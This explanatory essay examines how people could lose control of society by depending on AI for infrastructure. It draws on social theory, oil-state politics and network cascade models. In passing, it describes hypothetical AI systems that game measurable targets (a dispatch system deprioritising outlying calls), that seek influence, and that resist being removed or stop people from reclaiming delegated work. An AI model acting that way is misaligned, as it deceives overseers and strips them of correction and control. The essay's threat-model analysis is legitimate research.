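# Could people lose control through dependence on AI, without an AI takeover?

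## What it means to lose control through dependence

Loss of control through dependence is a proposed scenario in which people could stop directing their own societies without any AI system seizing power. AI systems would come to run the services and supply chains and make the decisions that people rely on, and would then break down, become unavailable or stop responding to the people who need them. By contrast, Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "AI takeover" for cases in which AI systems disempower humanity by actively seizing power.

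In a hypothetical city, AI systems run the water supply, food deliveries and emergency dispatch. The water system sets every pump and valve. Shops hold about two days' stock and reorder through software that plans each lorry's route. The dispatch system answers emergency calls and sends ambulances. The people who once did this work have retired or changed jobs, the maps of the pipes are years out of date, and nobody on the staff could do any of the work by hand. The mayor still has full legal authority over all three services, but if the pumps stopped, the mayor would have nobody to send who could run them.

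The city is invented, but Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They expect it to displace human labour gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in during an emergency or to reverse course later. They also point out that the consequences of a failure depend on where the software is used. A faulty model at a bank may send a customer a needless fraud alert, while a failed control system at a water utility may cut off the water supply.

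### Dependency, control and disempowerment

A dependency is a relation in which one person, organisation or system needs another in order to work. Dependencies are not bad in themselves. The city depended on its engineers before it depended on software, and it has always depended on electricity. It matters more whether the city has a fallback, meaning another way to get the service or make the decision when the usual one fails. A city with a standby crew and hand-operated valves can lose its water software and suffer only a temporary disruption.

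Control is harder to define, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes much of the writing on "loss of control" for not trying. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. Achieving a goal requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with obstacles, and parts whose own goals do not conflict with those of the whole. On the morning of the stoppage, the mayor can still set a goal, such as water in every tap by evening, but the loop no longer works because nobody can read the state of the network, work out which valves to open, or go and open them.

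Chin and colleagues also treat control as relative to a level and to a person or group. The city may have lost control of its pumps while the country keeps control of its water policy, and the software's supplier may have all the control the city lacks.

Effective control, then, is the practical ability, as distinct from the legal right, to see what a system does, change it, stop it and live with having stopped it. The first three correspond fairly closely to the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Dependence first weakens the fourth. The mayor can order the dispatch system off at any time, but there would then be no ambulances.

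Disempowerment is the loss of effective control over the course of society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes disempowered people as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, uses the word more narrowly. Its "situational disempowerment" is a condition of individuals and includes holding inaccurate beliefs about reality. A chatbot can badly mislead someone whose society governs itself well, and well-informed people can still be unable to run their own city, so figures about one kind of disempowerment should not be used to measure the other.

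Bales splits human disempowerment into three forms: domination, where others hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, where people lose the means to build a decent life; and disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. Bales drew these distinctions to analyse takeover, but incapacitation and disenfranchisement can also happen without one, because only domination requires someone to hold power over others. Residents whose taps run dry when a pump controller fails suffer a local kind of incapacitation. If the services run smoothly but follow priorities that voters cannot change, the result resembles disenfranchisement.

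### How a dependency is severed

A dependency is severed when the supply fails, is withdrawn, or continues without being accountable to the people who need it. These cases call for different remedies, and some are closer to a takeover than others.

The simplest way to lose control through dependence is for a system to fail. If a faulty update leaves a city's pump controller unable to start, people lose some control over the water supply, and no one else gains it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes two forms of larger failure. In a common-cause failure, one fault stops several systems at once, as a bad update can if the water and dispatch systems run on the same model. A cascade is a chain in which each failure helps to cause the next, such as when dry hydrants let a fire reach the building that houses the dispatch computers. Two services failing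 on the same day doesn't prove there was a cascade, because they may only share a supplier.

In a withdrawal, somebody cuts off software that still works, such as when the supplier ends the contract or a foreign government forbids the export. Anyone able to cut the service has power over the city even before using it. But that power belongs to a company or a state, and the AI system has no part in the decision. The city can negotiate, sue or look for a rival supplier, none of which would help with a broken controller.

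In the remaining case, water, food and ambulances still arrive, but nothing residents or councillors do changes how. *What failure looks like*, a LessWrong post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019), describes how this might happen. Machine learning is good at pursuing whatever people can measure, but what they can measure tends to drift away from what they want. Reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, so an automated police force rewarded for fewer reports might suppress complaints. Similarly, if the city's dispatch system were rewarded for a low average response time, it might improve its published figures by putting calls from outlying districts at the back of the queue.

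From the outside, this can look just like a takeover. In a later interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described two problems that help tell them apart. People might be unable to take back work they had delegated to a vast AI workforce both because they would have no other options and because the system could stop them. He was imagining a world with both problems, but either can occur without the other, and only the second amounts to a takeover. The test for the city would be to give it back its trained crews, maps and spare parts. If the city then regains control, the problem was dependence, but if the software works against the crews, it was a takeover.

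Writers disagree about whether AI gains the control that humans lose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes control eroding without a coup, through small and apparently sensible decisions, until nobody can disentangle AI from essential infrastructure without risking collapse. In that account, AIs still end up with effective control. Chin and colleagues hold that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without AI gaining any. They are clearly right about cases where systems fail. The matter is less clear when services keep running without being accountable to anyone, and may depend on whether a system that nobody controls can itself be said to have control.

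### People who need systems, and institutions that need people

People depend on the systems that supply them, and those systems also depend on people. Governments and companies need people's work, taxes and consent, which gives them a reason to serve people even when nobody compels them to. Kulveit and colleagues call this effect implicit alignment, as distinct from explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice.

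This second dependence can end without anything breaking. When the city employed several hundred water workers, a strike could stop the pumps, so the council had reason to listen to them. Once software does the work, the council no longer has that reason, although the water is as good as before. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that a state living mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. They call the overall process gradual disempowerment. It could happen to a society without any outage, and a society could also have a terrible outage while its institutions still needed everyone. Residents are in a bad position when they depend more on the service while the people who run it depend less on them.

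AI systems themselves depend on electricity, water and telecommunications, as Pendleton and colleagues note, so AI and infrastructure can depend on each other. But this dependence is between machines, so it gives the public bargaining power only if people still control the supply.

### Outage, collapse and permanent loss

An outage is an interruption that leaves the means of repair intact. Sienicki and Sienicki define a more severe event, civilisational collapse, as a large and persistent decline in the organisational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that sustain global civilisation. They allow that a society might recover from a collapse, perhaps after centuries. A permanent loss of control means that people have no realistic way to regain it. This can happen without a collapse, while people are numerous, healthy and rich.

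Sienicki and Sienicki are strict about the last category. Dependence does not qualify, nor does temporary delegation, nor an interruption that ends. Even failing to recover by some particular date is insufficient evidence of permanence; there has to be a reason why recovery stays out of reach. They put the structure into a short piece of probability. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and let E be any of three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Let Q be the chance of avoiding all three once C has happened. Then

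P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

They attach no numbers to it. If, for illustration, the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and societies would escape a permanent outcome 95% of the time, the first term is 0.5%. Better fallbacks would shrink it further by raising Q, but might do little to reduce the second term, which covers the case where services never stop and people lose their say anyway.

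### Three earlier versions of the idea

The idea is much older than modern AI. In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined people living underground in single cells, where a worldwide Machine supplies air, food, light, music and conversation. They give up respirators, which they need to visit the surface, because nobody sees any point in going. Each worker knows one part of the Machine, and no one understands the whole. When the music develops a fault, a woman named Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. She threatens to complain to the Central Committee, but learns that such complaints must pass through the committee she is complaining about. People get used to the faults. When the beds later fail to appear, the crowd suspects that someone is tampering with the Machine to make himself king, but the Machine is actually breaking down, and the Mending Apparatus also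 needs repair.

The repair machinery in Forster's story does use force earlier, when it drags Vashti's son back from the surface, but the end comes through decay. The end is also not quite permanent, because the son has met exiles living above ground and expects them to outlast the cities. In present terms, the exiles are a surviving fallback, though people in the cities had refused to believe in them.

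*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) reprinted a passage that has become the standard statement of the argument that people could lose control through dependence. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil before learning that it was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy called the crimes insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. The passage argues that people could lose control without voluntarily handing over power or having machines seize it. People let machines make more decisions because the machines decide better, and society grows more complex, until no human is capable of making the decisions that keep it running. By then, switching the machines off "would amount to suicide".

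The passage starts from the strong assumption that machines can do everything better than people. It also moves quickly from needing the machines to accepting all their decisions. People would suffer terribly without electricity, but they still decide a good deal about power companies, partly because some of them know how to run and repair a grid. The argument holds only if that knowledge disappears, and the only reason offered for this is complexity. The alternative that follows is quoted less often. It is an extreme form of the second direction of dependence, in which a small elite keeps control of the machines and everyone else becomes superfluous because no one needs their work.

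Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes this loss of control in two parts. In the first, "going out with a whimper", measurable goals gradually displace human intentions, and there may never be a moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. In the second, "going out with a bang", society reaches a point at which it could not recover from a correlated automation failure. A local shock, such as a war or a natural disaster, pushes a few automated systems into conditions they were not trained for, and their failures push other systems into such conditions too. The post also includes a quieter variant, in which military leaders issue an order and find it ignored.

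The second part, though, relies on AI systems that seek influence. Christiano says the key difference from an ordinary accident is that these powerful systems survive the crash and people probably cannot get rid of them. Without influence-seeking, the cascade is still possible, but an account based on dependence alone needs another explanation for why nobody recovers. These three texts show that the idea is coherent, but they cannot establish how likely any of it is.

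### A chain of four steps

Put as a claim that evidence could bear on, loss of control through dependence has four steps.

| Step | What has to be true | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI comes to stand between people and what they need | Data on deployment and suppliers; social theory on why organisations delegate |
| 2 | That link can be cut, or can stop answering to people | Reports on blackouts and outages; network models; cases of cut-off services; studies of decision-making |
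| 3 | People cannot replace it in time | Experiments on skill; cases of cut-off services; recovery drills |
| 4 | The loss is not repaired | Scenario studies and drills; social theory on who would want it repaired |

In the third step, a replacement comes "in time" if building it takes less time than people can manage without the service. A household can go far longer without a payroll system than without water. If the service keeps running but no one controls it any longer, there is no such deadline, so nothing forces anyone to start building a replacement.

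The probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of each later step, given the ones before it. If each of four steps has a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the whole chain has about a 6% chance. Estimating each step separately and multiplying the results would mislead, because one decision can affect several steps. When the city let its water engineers go, it became both more dependent on the software and less able to replace it.

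## Arguments from social theory: dependence as a source of power

Sociologists worked out how dependence gives one party power over another long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to colleagues who ranked the members of a community from most to least powerful, as if power belonged to a person. Someone may dominate one acquaintance and give way to another, so it means little to call a person powerful without saying over whom. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and argued that it equals B's dependence on A:

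P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence on A grows with how much B wants what A supplies, and shrinks as it becomes easier for B to get the same thing elsewhere. The time, money or effort needed to switch also matters, so an alternative that would take two years to set up does little to reduce dependence. Emerson left open exactly how B's desire and the availability of alternatives combine, and thought only observation could settle it. B also has power over A to the extent that A needs B.

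### A city and its water supplier

Suppose the city buys its pump software from a company but still employs a crew that can work the valves by hand. If the company doubles its fee, the council can refuse, switch the software off and send out the crew. Residents would have weak water pressure for a while and the council would pay a lot of overtime, but the company would lose a customer it wants to keep. Because both sides would lose something, neither can force the other to accept much.

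Ten years later the crew has retired. Residents want water as much as before, and the software may not have changed. But the council has no other way to supply it, so it would have to accept a fee it once would have refused. If the company has signed up hundreds of other cities, it also has less to lose from a quarrel with this one. Emerson illustrated a similar argument with invented scores from 1 to 5, which can be used here too.

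| Situation | City's dependence on company | Company's dependence on city | Company's power advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual crew still on staff | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Crew gone, company still small | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Crew gone, company serves hundreds of cities | 5 | 1 | 4 |

This may not show in daily life. Emerson treated power as a potential that becomes visible only when one side demands something the other does not want to give. The council might not notice for years that its position had weakened, until the contract came up for renewal.

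Emerson's theory fits a withdrawal better than a breakdown, because its actors are people and groups with their own goals. A pump controller is not such an actor, so when it crashes, the council has nobody to bargain with.

Emerson expected lopsided relationships to be unstable, because the stronger side tends to use its advantage and the weaker side then looks for relief. The weaker side can come to want the resource less, find another source, make itself more valuable to the stronger side, or join with others in the same position so that the stronger side has no alternative to dealing with them. Residents can't do much to reduce their need for water, but the council could train a new crew or form a buying group with other cities so that the company has to deal with all of them at once. The theory alone does not predict which of these will happen.

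Emerson also described "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its own values until giving in hurts less, although the imbalance of power remains. Residents might come to regard dry taps after ten at night as normal, much as the people in Forster's story got used to the Machine's faults. Complaints would then fall, and anyone counting them would wrongly conclude that the problem was going away.

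The direct evidence for the theory comes from settings much smaller than a city. In two experiments Emerson reported, people conformed more to a group the more they had invested in it, and less if other groups accepted them. *An Empirical Investigation of the Relationship Between Perceived Position Power*, a questionnaire study of 53 managers, found that those who depended more on others thought their position gave them less power. Both results fit the theory, but a manager's sense of power is very different from a utility's ability to dictate terms, so applying the equation to cities and states is an extrapolation.

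### Institutions that stop needing people

The arrival of a third party can also shift dependence. Emerson imagined two children who take turns because they have only each other to play with. Then another child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The child with two playmates gradually starts to dominate the child with one, without any of them necessarily understanding why. In the city, the council and its water workers were the original pair, and the software company was the new arrival.

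Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about whole societies. In Emerson's terms, citizens' power over a state equals the state's dependence on its citizens, and implicit alignment is what that power produces. Their case has six steps:

1. Economies, states and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, though imperfectly, and nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
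2. People keep them that way through both explicit controls and implicit alignment.
3. As the systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others.
6. If several systems drift in the same direction, people end up disempowered.

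The economic argument is that production depends on what people can pay for, and most people rely on wages to pay. Shops stock coffee, for example, because customers can buy it. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and payments for labour have made up about 60% for over a century. If firms buy AI labour instead, less money reaches workers, and production gradually shifts towards those who have the money. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to do the rest. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it could compete with people at almost all cognitive work, including the more complex jobs that displaced workers used to move into.

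This outcome can arise even if no firm wants it. A company that keeps people checking every decision may lose business to one that does not. Expectations alone can speed up the process, because employers stop training people for a job that looks likely to disappear, and students stop choosing it, before any software can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. The city might run out of young valve engineers years before the software was ready, and would then lose its manual fallback.

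States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged governments to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator relies on guards who might refuse to shoot. AI could supply revenue, surveillance and force without anyone who might refuse.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to hold them and pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems produce and pass on most culture, a harmful idea could keep spreading after it had ruined the people who held it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an otherwise sceptical online essay, accepts that this limit would disappear but argues that another would remain, because people would still choose what to watch and read, and would tend to copy neighbours who were visibly doing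 well.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy state tries to rescue a failing economy, it often just moves the burden. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This makes up for lost wages, but people now depend on the state for their living, while the state no longer depends on them for tax. Both changes shift power from citizens to the state. Companies can also spend their profits on changing the rules, as the tobacco industry did for decades by influencing both governments and public attitudes.

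Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Their premises lead much more easily to the relative form, because people in a rich economy would go hungry only if AI-driven businesses outbid them for land and energy and governments let it happen.

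### The comparison with oil states

No society has yet stopped needing human work, so Kulveit and colleagues look instead at countries that depend on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states. A government that sells oil abroad has less need to tax its citizens, and it can use the income to keep the army and wealthy families loyal. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this makes such governments less accountable to their citizens. The broader idea that resource wealth damages a country's politics or economy is called the "resource curse".

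Statistical studies disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, including outside the Middle East. But those countries differ in many ways besides oil, and a badly governed country may rely on oil because little else in its economy works. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead followed individual countries over much longer periods to see whether each became more authoritarian as its reliance on resources grew. They found no such pattern, and some of their results suggested the opposite. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after the 1970s, when the governments of many producing countries took over their oil industries and began to keep far more of the revenue. If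 they are right, the effect depends on who receives the income, which is consistent with Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

Norway is a counterexample. It spends the proceeds of its sovereign wealth fund on public services, while Alaska's fund distributes its dividends (Trammell and Ho, 2026, *Controlling the capital after AGI*). Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that a windfall does less damage where people already firmly control the government that receives it.

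Oil states are an imperfect guide. They still need nurses, clerks and soldiers, so none has stopped depending on people to the degree that Kulveit and colleagues imagine. On the other hand, an AI company would earn some of its income from local customers, at least at first, whereas oil exporters sell mainly to foreigners. At most, these countries show that when a government no longer needs to tax people, their influence over it may weaken, but does not always do so.

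### An accumulation of small harms

Gradual disempowerment might never involve a crisis, but Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a slow process that ends in one. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until an event triggers a collapse from which society cannot recover. She contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe.

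Suppose that in the city, faked phone calls have taught staff to distrust spoken instructions, falling tax revenue has left the spare-parts store empty, and many residents no longer believe official warnings. The water still runs, but a burst main that once caused an afternoon of trouble is now harder to deal with. Staff spend hours checking whether the order to close a valve is genuine, they have no replacement when the valve breaks, and residents drink tap water after the council has told them to boil it.

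Kasirzadeh takes her vocabulary from systems analysis. A disturbance starts in one part of a system and spreads through its connections. Feedback amplifies it, and past some threshold the whole system changes state. Researchers can use mathematical models of cascades to study whether real networks have such thresholds.

Her own example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and faked material has made rational public debate nearly impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts set off economic crashes, riots and eventually wars, and governments are too busy with their own emergencies to work together.

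This thought experiment illustrates the hypothesis imperfectly. Under the hypothesis, a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, but a blackout across three continents would be a disaster for a healthy one too, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier harms contribute. The trigger is also a deliberate attack, which loss of control through dependence does not require.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She answers that today's societies are far more tightly connected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. But economies and supply chains also recovered from the pandemic, so it is better evidence that harm can spread widely than that it would be irreversible.

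Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, pays more attention to why harms would reinforce each other. In a polycrisis, several crises interact and do more damage than they would separately. Bales's model consists of three claims: that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these will do much more damage together than separately, and that the total will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. If cyberattacks alone would do 10 units of damage and disinformation alone another 10, the second claim requires a total well above 20.

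The main reason to expect this is that some harms damage society's ability to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as COVID-19 did in Britain's health services. People rich enough to use private hospitals have less reason to worry when a public one shuts down. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree that there is a problem.

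Bales describes several routes from there to catastrophe, and the one called "systemic control loss" comes closest to loss of control through dependence. In this scenario, groups that delegate to AI outcompete those that do not, until AI systems make most of the important decisions. The systems then serve the narrow interests of whoever deployed them, or pursue measurable targets such as GDP, the problem Christiano described. Elites who benefit have little reason to intervene, and any group that delegates less while others do not becomes less competitive. By then people may also lack the skills to work out what has gone wrong.

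Bales acknowledges that this proves little, and compares the exercise to NASA's studies of how a space mission might fail. Engineers look for failures plausible enough to prepare for, without claiming that any will happen. The model also excludes helpful effects by design, such as AI that strengthens cyber defences, or a dramatic accident that leads to better regulation. That is sensible in a search for dangers, but it means that nobody can infer a probability from the result.

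Social theory about dependence in general has the same limit, because argument alone cannot show how strong the incentives are, how quickly anything is changing, or whether opposing forces would prevail. The theory bears mainly on the first and last steps of the chain, offering reasons why organisations would hand work to AI and why those in charge might not want to hand it back. Argument can show that such a process is coherent and does not require anyone to act maliciously. Researchers can also use it to decide what to measure, such as whether utilities keep their manual crews.

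### Living on property

Retired people often live well without working. They draw on savings, pensions and investments, and the law protects what they own. If people own the machines that do all the work, perhaps everyone could live this way.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this objection to Kulveit and colleagues. AI may end wages, but the income would then go to the owners of capital, who are human, and AI systems could invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax it heavily. The essay accepts that wealth would become very concentrated. Its author expects this to produce a few powerful people rather than a powerless humanity, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals people did not intend. He or she guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration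 of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

That would be little comfort to most people. If a few dozen shareholders control the city's water, its residents have lost control even though humanity has not. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, another online essay, warns that AI able to replace labour would give society less incentive to care about people while entrenching those who already hold power. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do.

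In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Millidge (2025) doubts that even the owners of capital would keep their position. Europe's landed aristocrats entered the industrial revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system. Within 100 to 200 years they had little influence or none. The most profitable kind of capital had changed from land to factories and railways. Aristocrats could not simply buy a share of everything new, because much of the growth came from young firms that often needed little outside money. Some of the gains went to founders and managers who understood the new businesses better than their investors did. Millidge expects the owners of today's assets to face the same difficulties in an economy full of AI agents.

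Readers of the essay objected that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average, and others answered that these families are a tiny remnant of the old landowning class. Both can be true, since a family can stay rich while its class loses its dominance. The aristocrats' history is therefore reasonable evidence that owners can lose relative power, but it does not show that owners would become unable to meet their basic needs. It also does not show that AI systems would take their place, because the aristocrats lost their dominance to other people.

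People who own nothing would have to live on payments from the state, and many worry that those payments would last only as long as the powerful chose to continue them. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, because essentially every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour it does not consider very valuable, especially the elderly. This is a fair point, but today's pensioners live among workers who are paying for the system and expect to draw on it one day. A country where hardly anyone works would lack that support.

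Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing the wealth by how much control they would give people over the capital. A basic income gives people cash and leaves them only their vote. A state investment fund adds some influence over companies through the government, and shares that citizens hold directly add more. A deliberately extreme scheme would give people the most control by letting each citizen shut down a piece of valuable equipment, much as strikers withdraw their labour. In Emerson's terms, this would make the people who run the economy depend on everyone else again.

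Trammell and Ho acknowledge that such switches would carry immense risks if attached to critical infrastructure. Another problem is that if nobody in the city can work the valves by hand, residents who used a switch to stop the pumps would be left without water. Owning shares in the water company would not solve this either.

### AI's dependence on people

Another objection is that AI and people depend on each other equally. AI Impacts, a research group, made this argument against the idea that an AI system might suddenly kill everyone. AI runs on electricity from grids that people operate and repair. The specialised chips it uses last about five to seven years, and replacing them involves one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten, and engineers learned it on the job. An AI system that killed these people would probably destroy itself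 too.

That gives a calculating AI system a good reason to keep people alive, but it protects much less against losing control through dependence, because a faulty controller can fail without any calculation about its own survival. Mutual dependence can even make an accident worse. If the grid and the software need each other to run, each may have to wait for the other before it can restart.

Mutual dependence helps more when the danger is that institutions stop serving people, but it mostly helps those who are hard to replace. Grid operators and chip engineers would have a great deal of bargaining power, while a retired shopkeeper would have none and would depend on those workers to use theirs on everyone's behalf. Emerson saw organised labour as an example of how weaker parties restore the balance of power, but it works only if enough of the people who are hard to replace take part.

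This source of power may not last, either, because AI could learn the skills it lacks. AI Impacts replies that AI would have to practise them, and that people would notice an AI system making chips or maintaining its own power supply. That is a persuasive argument against a secret plot, but loss of control through dependence doesn't require secrecy. Companies would pay for AI to practise these skills and would announce it as progress.

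### Resistance and conflict

Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for scenarios in which people are strangely passive. In their accounts, feedback only makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička attributes this to technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society simply adjusts.

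The paper describes several social mechanisms that could change what happens. People act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right, just as depositors who wrongly think a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. They also organise, as when English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Some people may become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others rebel against systems that seem to limit their freedom. Jedlička can imagine the two groups becoming political enemies.

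The paper uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval caused by the expectation of a technological breakthrough, before the breakthrough arrives. If enough people expect to lose control, their reaction might prevent the loss, making the prediction self-defeating.

This is a real gap in the gradual scenarios, though Kulveit and colleagues do expect AI-powered policing to make protest less effective. Emerson's equation suggests another concern, that resistance could work well early on, when the harm is still hard to see, but badly once everyone can see it. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios still needed scripts from them. The machine-breakers had less, and Jedlička acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived.

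Some of the mechanisms could also weaken human control. Jedlička discusses lock-in, in which early choices become hard to reverse because so much else has been built around them, as happened with the width of railway tracks. A city that had rebuilt its whole water network around one company's software would similarly find it hard to switch. Jedlička accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and does not specify when each mechanism would be decisive. The critique is a good reason to expect more varied futures than the gradual scenarios describe, but it does not establish how much less likely the bad ones are.

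Its most useful point about whether a loss of control would be permanent may be that countries regulate AI differently. Europe, China and the United States already do, and Jedlička expects them to keep diverging. If some countries keep trained crews and manual controls, others could learn from them after a failure, which makes a permanent worldwide loss less likely. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries which hold back would fall behind economically, so that the most powerful economies would be those where people have the least say. How far behind they would fall depends partly on what it costs to keep a crew that can work the valves by hand, and neither paper offers an estimate.

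## Network models: how failures pass between systems that need each other

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis relies on a threshold past which a weakened society collapses. Physicists and engineers study thresholds like this with network models, in which they delete some parts of a simulated system and calculate how much of the rest keeps working. Their results are relevant to the second step of the chain, where the link between people and a service fails. A model can show that a certain pattern of dependence would let a small failure grow into a very large one, but not how often this happens, because the modeller has to choose the pattern first.

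### A single network

A network consists of nodes, such as substations or computers, joined by links, such as cables. In the simplest kind, a random network, every pair of nodes has the same small chance of being linked. The average number of links per node, k, is the network's average degree. A cluster is a set of nodes that can all reach one another along links. Unless links are very scarce, one cluster is far larger than all the others.

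Percolation theory, a branch of statistical physics, describes what happens to a network's largest connected cluster as nodes disappear. A node counts as working only if it belongs to that cluster, because an undamaged substation with no route to a generator can't supply anyone.

Suppose an accident destroys nodes at random and leaves a share p of them. Let P be the share of the original nodes that still work. P is smaller than p because some of the survivors have lost their connections. Each of a survivor's links leads to a working node with probability P, and the chance that none of them does is exp(−kP), where exp is the exponential function. This gives

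P = p(1 − exp(−kP))

The equation has a solution above zero only if p is greater than 1/k, so a network with four links per node falls apart when only a quarter of its nodes are left. Before that point it shrinks smoothly, and each further loss does only a little more damage.

### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) examines what changes when two networks depend on each other. Networks A and B have equal numbers of nodes, and each node in A is paired with one in B. If either node in a pair fails, so does the other. For example, every control computer might draw its power from one substation, which works only under that computer's control.

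An accident at a few substations then sets off a cascade:

1. The damaged substations stop, and so do the computers they powered.
2. The gaps cut some undamaged substations off from the largest cluster of the grid. These stop too, along with their computers.
3. The cables between computers follow different routes from the power lines, so the missing computers isolate a different set of survivors. Those computers stop and take their substations down with them.
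4. The new gaps in the grid cut off more substations, and the process repeats until a round causes no further failures.

At the end, every working substation can reach every other one through working substations, and the same is true of the computers. A node now needs a connection in both networks. If the networks are random and unrelated, with the same average degree, the two chances multiply:

P = p(1 − exp(−kP))²

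The only change is the square, but it has a large effect. Buldyrev and colleagues showed that the whole system collapses when p falls below 2.4554/k, compared with 1/k for one network. With k = 4, the threshold rises from 25% of nodes surviving to about 61%. Solving both equations for k = 4 gives these results:

| Nodes lost at the start | Still working, one network | Still working, two coupled networks |
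|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |

Coupling makes little difference in small accidents. An operator who had seen the system survive several 10% losses would have good reason to think it was sturdy. But as the initial loss rises from 38% to 40%, the share still working falls from more than a third to about 31% at the threshold, then drops abruptly to zero. *The fragility of interdependency*, a commentary by Vespignani published alongside the paper, pointed out that this abrupt drop makes a complete breakdown harder to anticipate than in a single network.

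The collapse is abrupt in the sense that slightly more initial damage can turn partial failure into total collapse, but it need not be quick. After an initial loss of 40%, about 53% of nodes still work after the first round of disconnections and 43% after the second. The cascade then slows down. About 34% still work after the fifth round and 27% after the tenth, but none do by the fifteenth. In an earlier, longer draft, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) showed that cascades last longer the closer the initial damage is to the threshold. The slow stretch might give engineers a chance to step in, but they can't use the model to estimate how long they would have, because it measures time in rounds, not hours.

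Coupling also reverses a well-known result about hubs, which are nodes with exceptionally many links. In a single network, hubs protect against random failures, because most of the nodes lost are minor and the hubs hold the rest together. In coupled networks, a hub may depend on a partner with only one or two links. A major substation could then fail because its control computer lost its only network connection. For the same average number of links, a network with hubs also has more poorly connected nodes, which are the easiest to cut off. Buldyrev and colleagues found that a pair of coupled networks withstood less random damage when links were spread more unequally among the nodes.

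### When only some nodes depend on the other network

Few real systems depend on each other this completely. Some substations run without computers, and some computers have their own generators. In *Interdependent networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) therefore let only a fraction of the nodes in each network depend on the other network. The other nodes, called autonomous nodes, keep working when the other network fails, as long as they stay connected to their own.

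The system still collapses abruptly when coupling is strong, but when coupling is weak it shrinks gradually to nothing, as a single network does. Parshani and colleagues calculated the coupling strength at which the collapse changes from gradual to abrupt. If every node in B needs A, this happens when about 21% of the nodes in A need B. This figure holds for random networks that have equal average degrees and are not too sparse.

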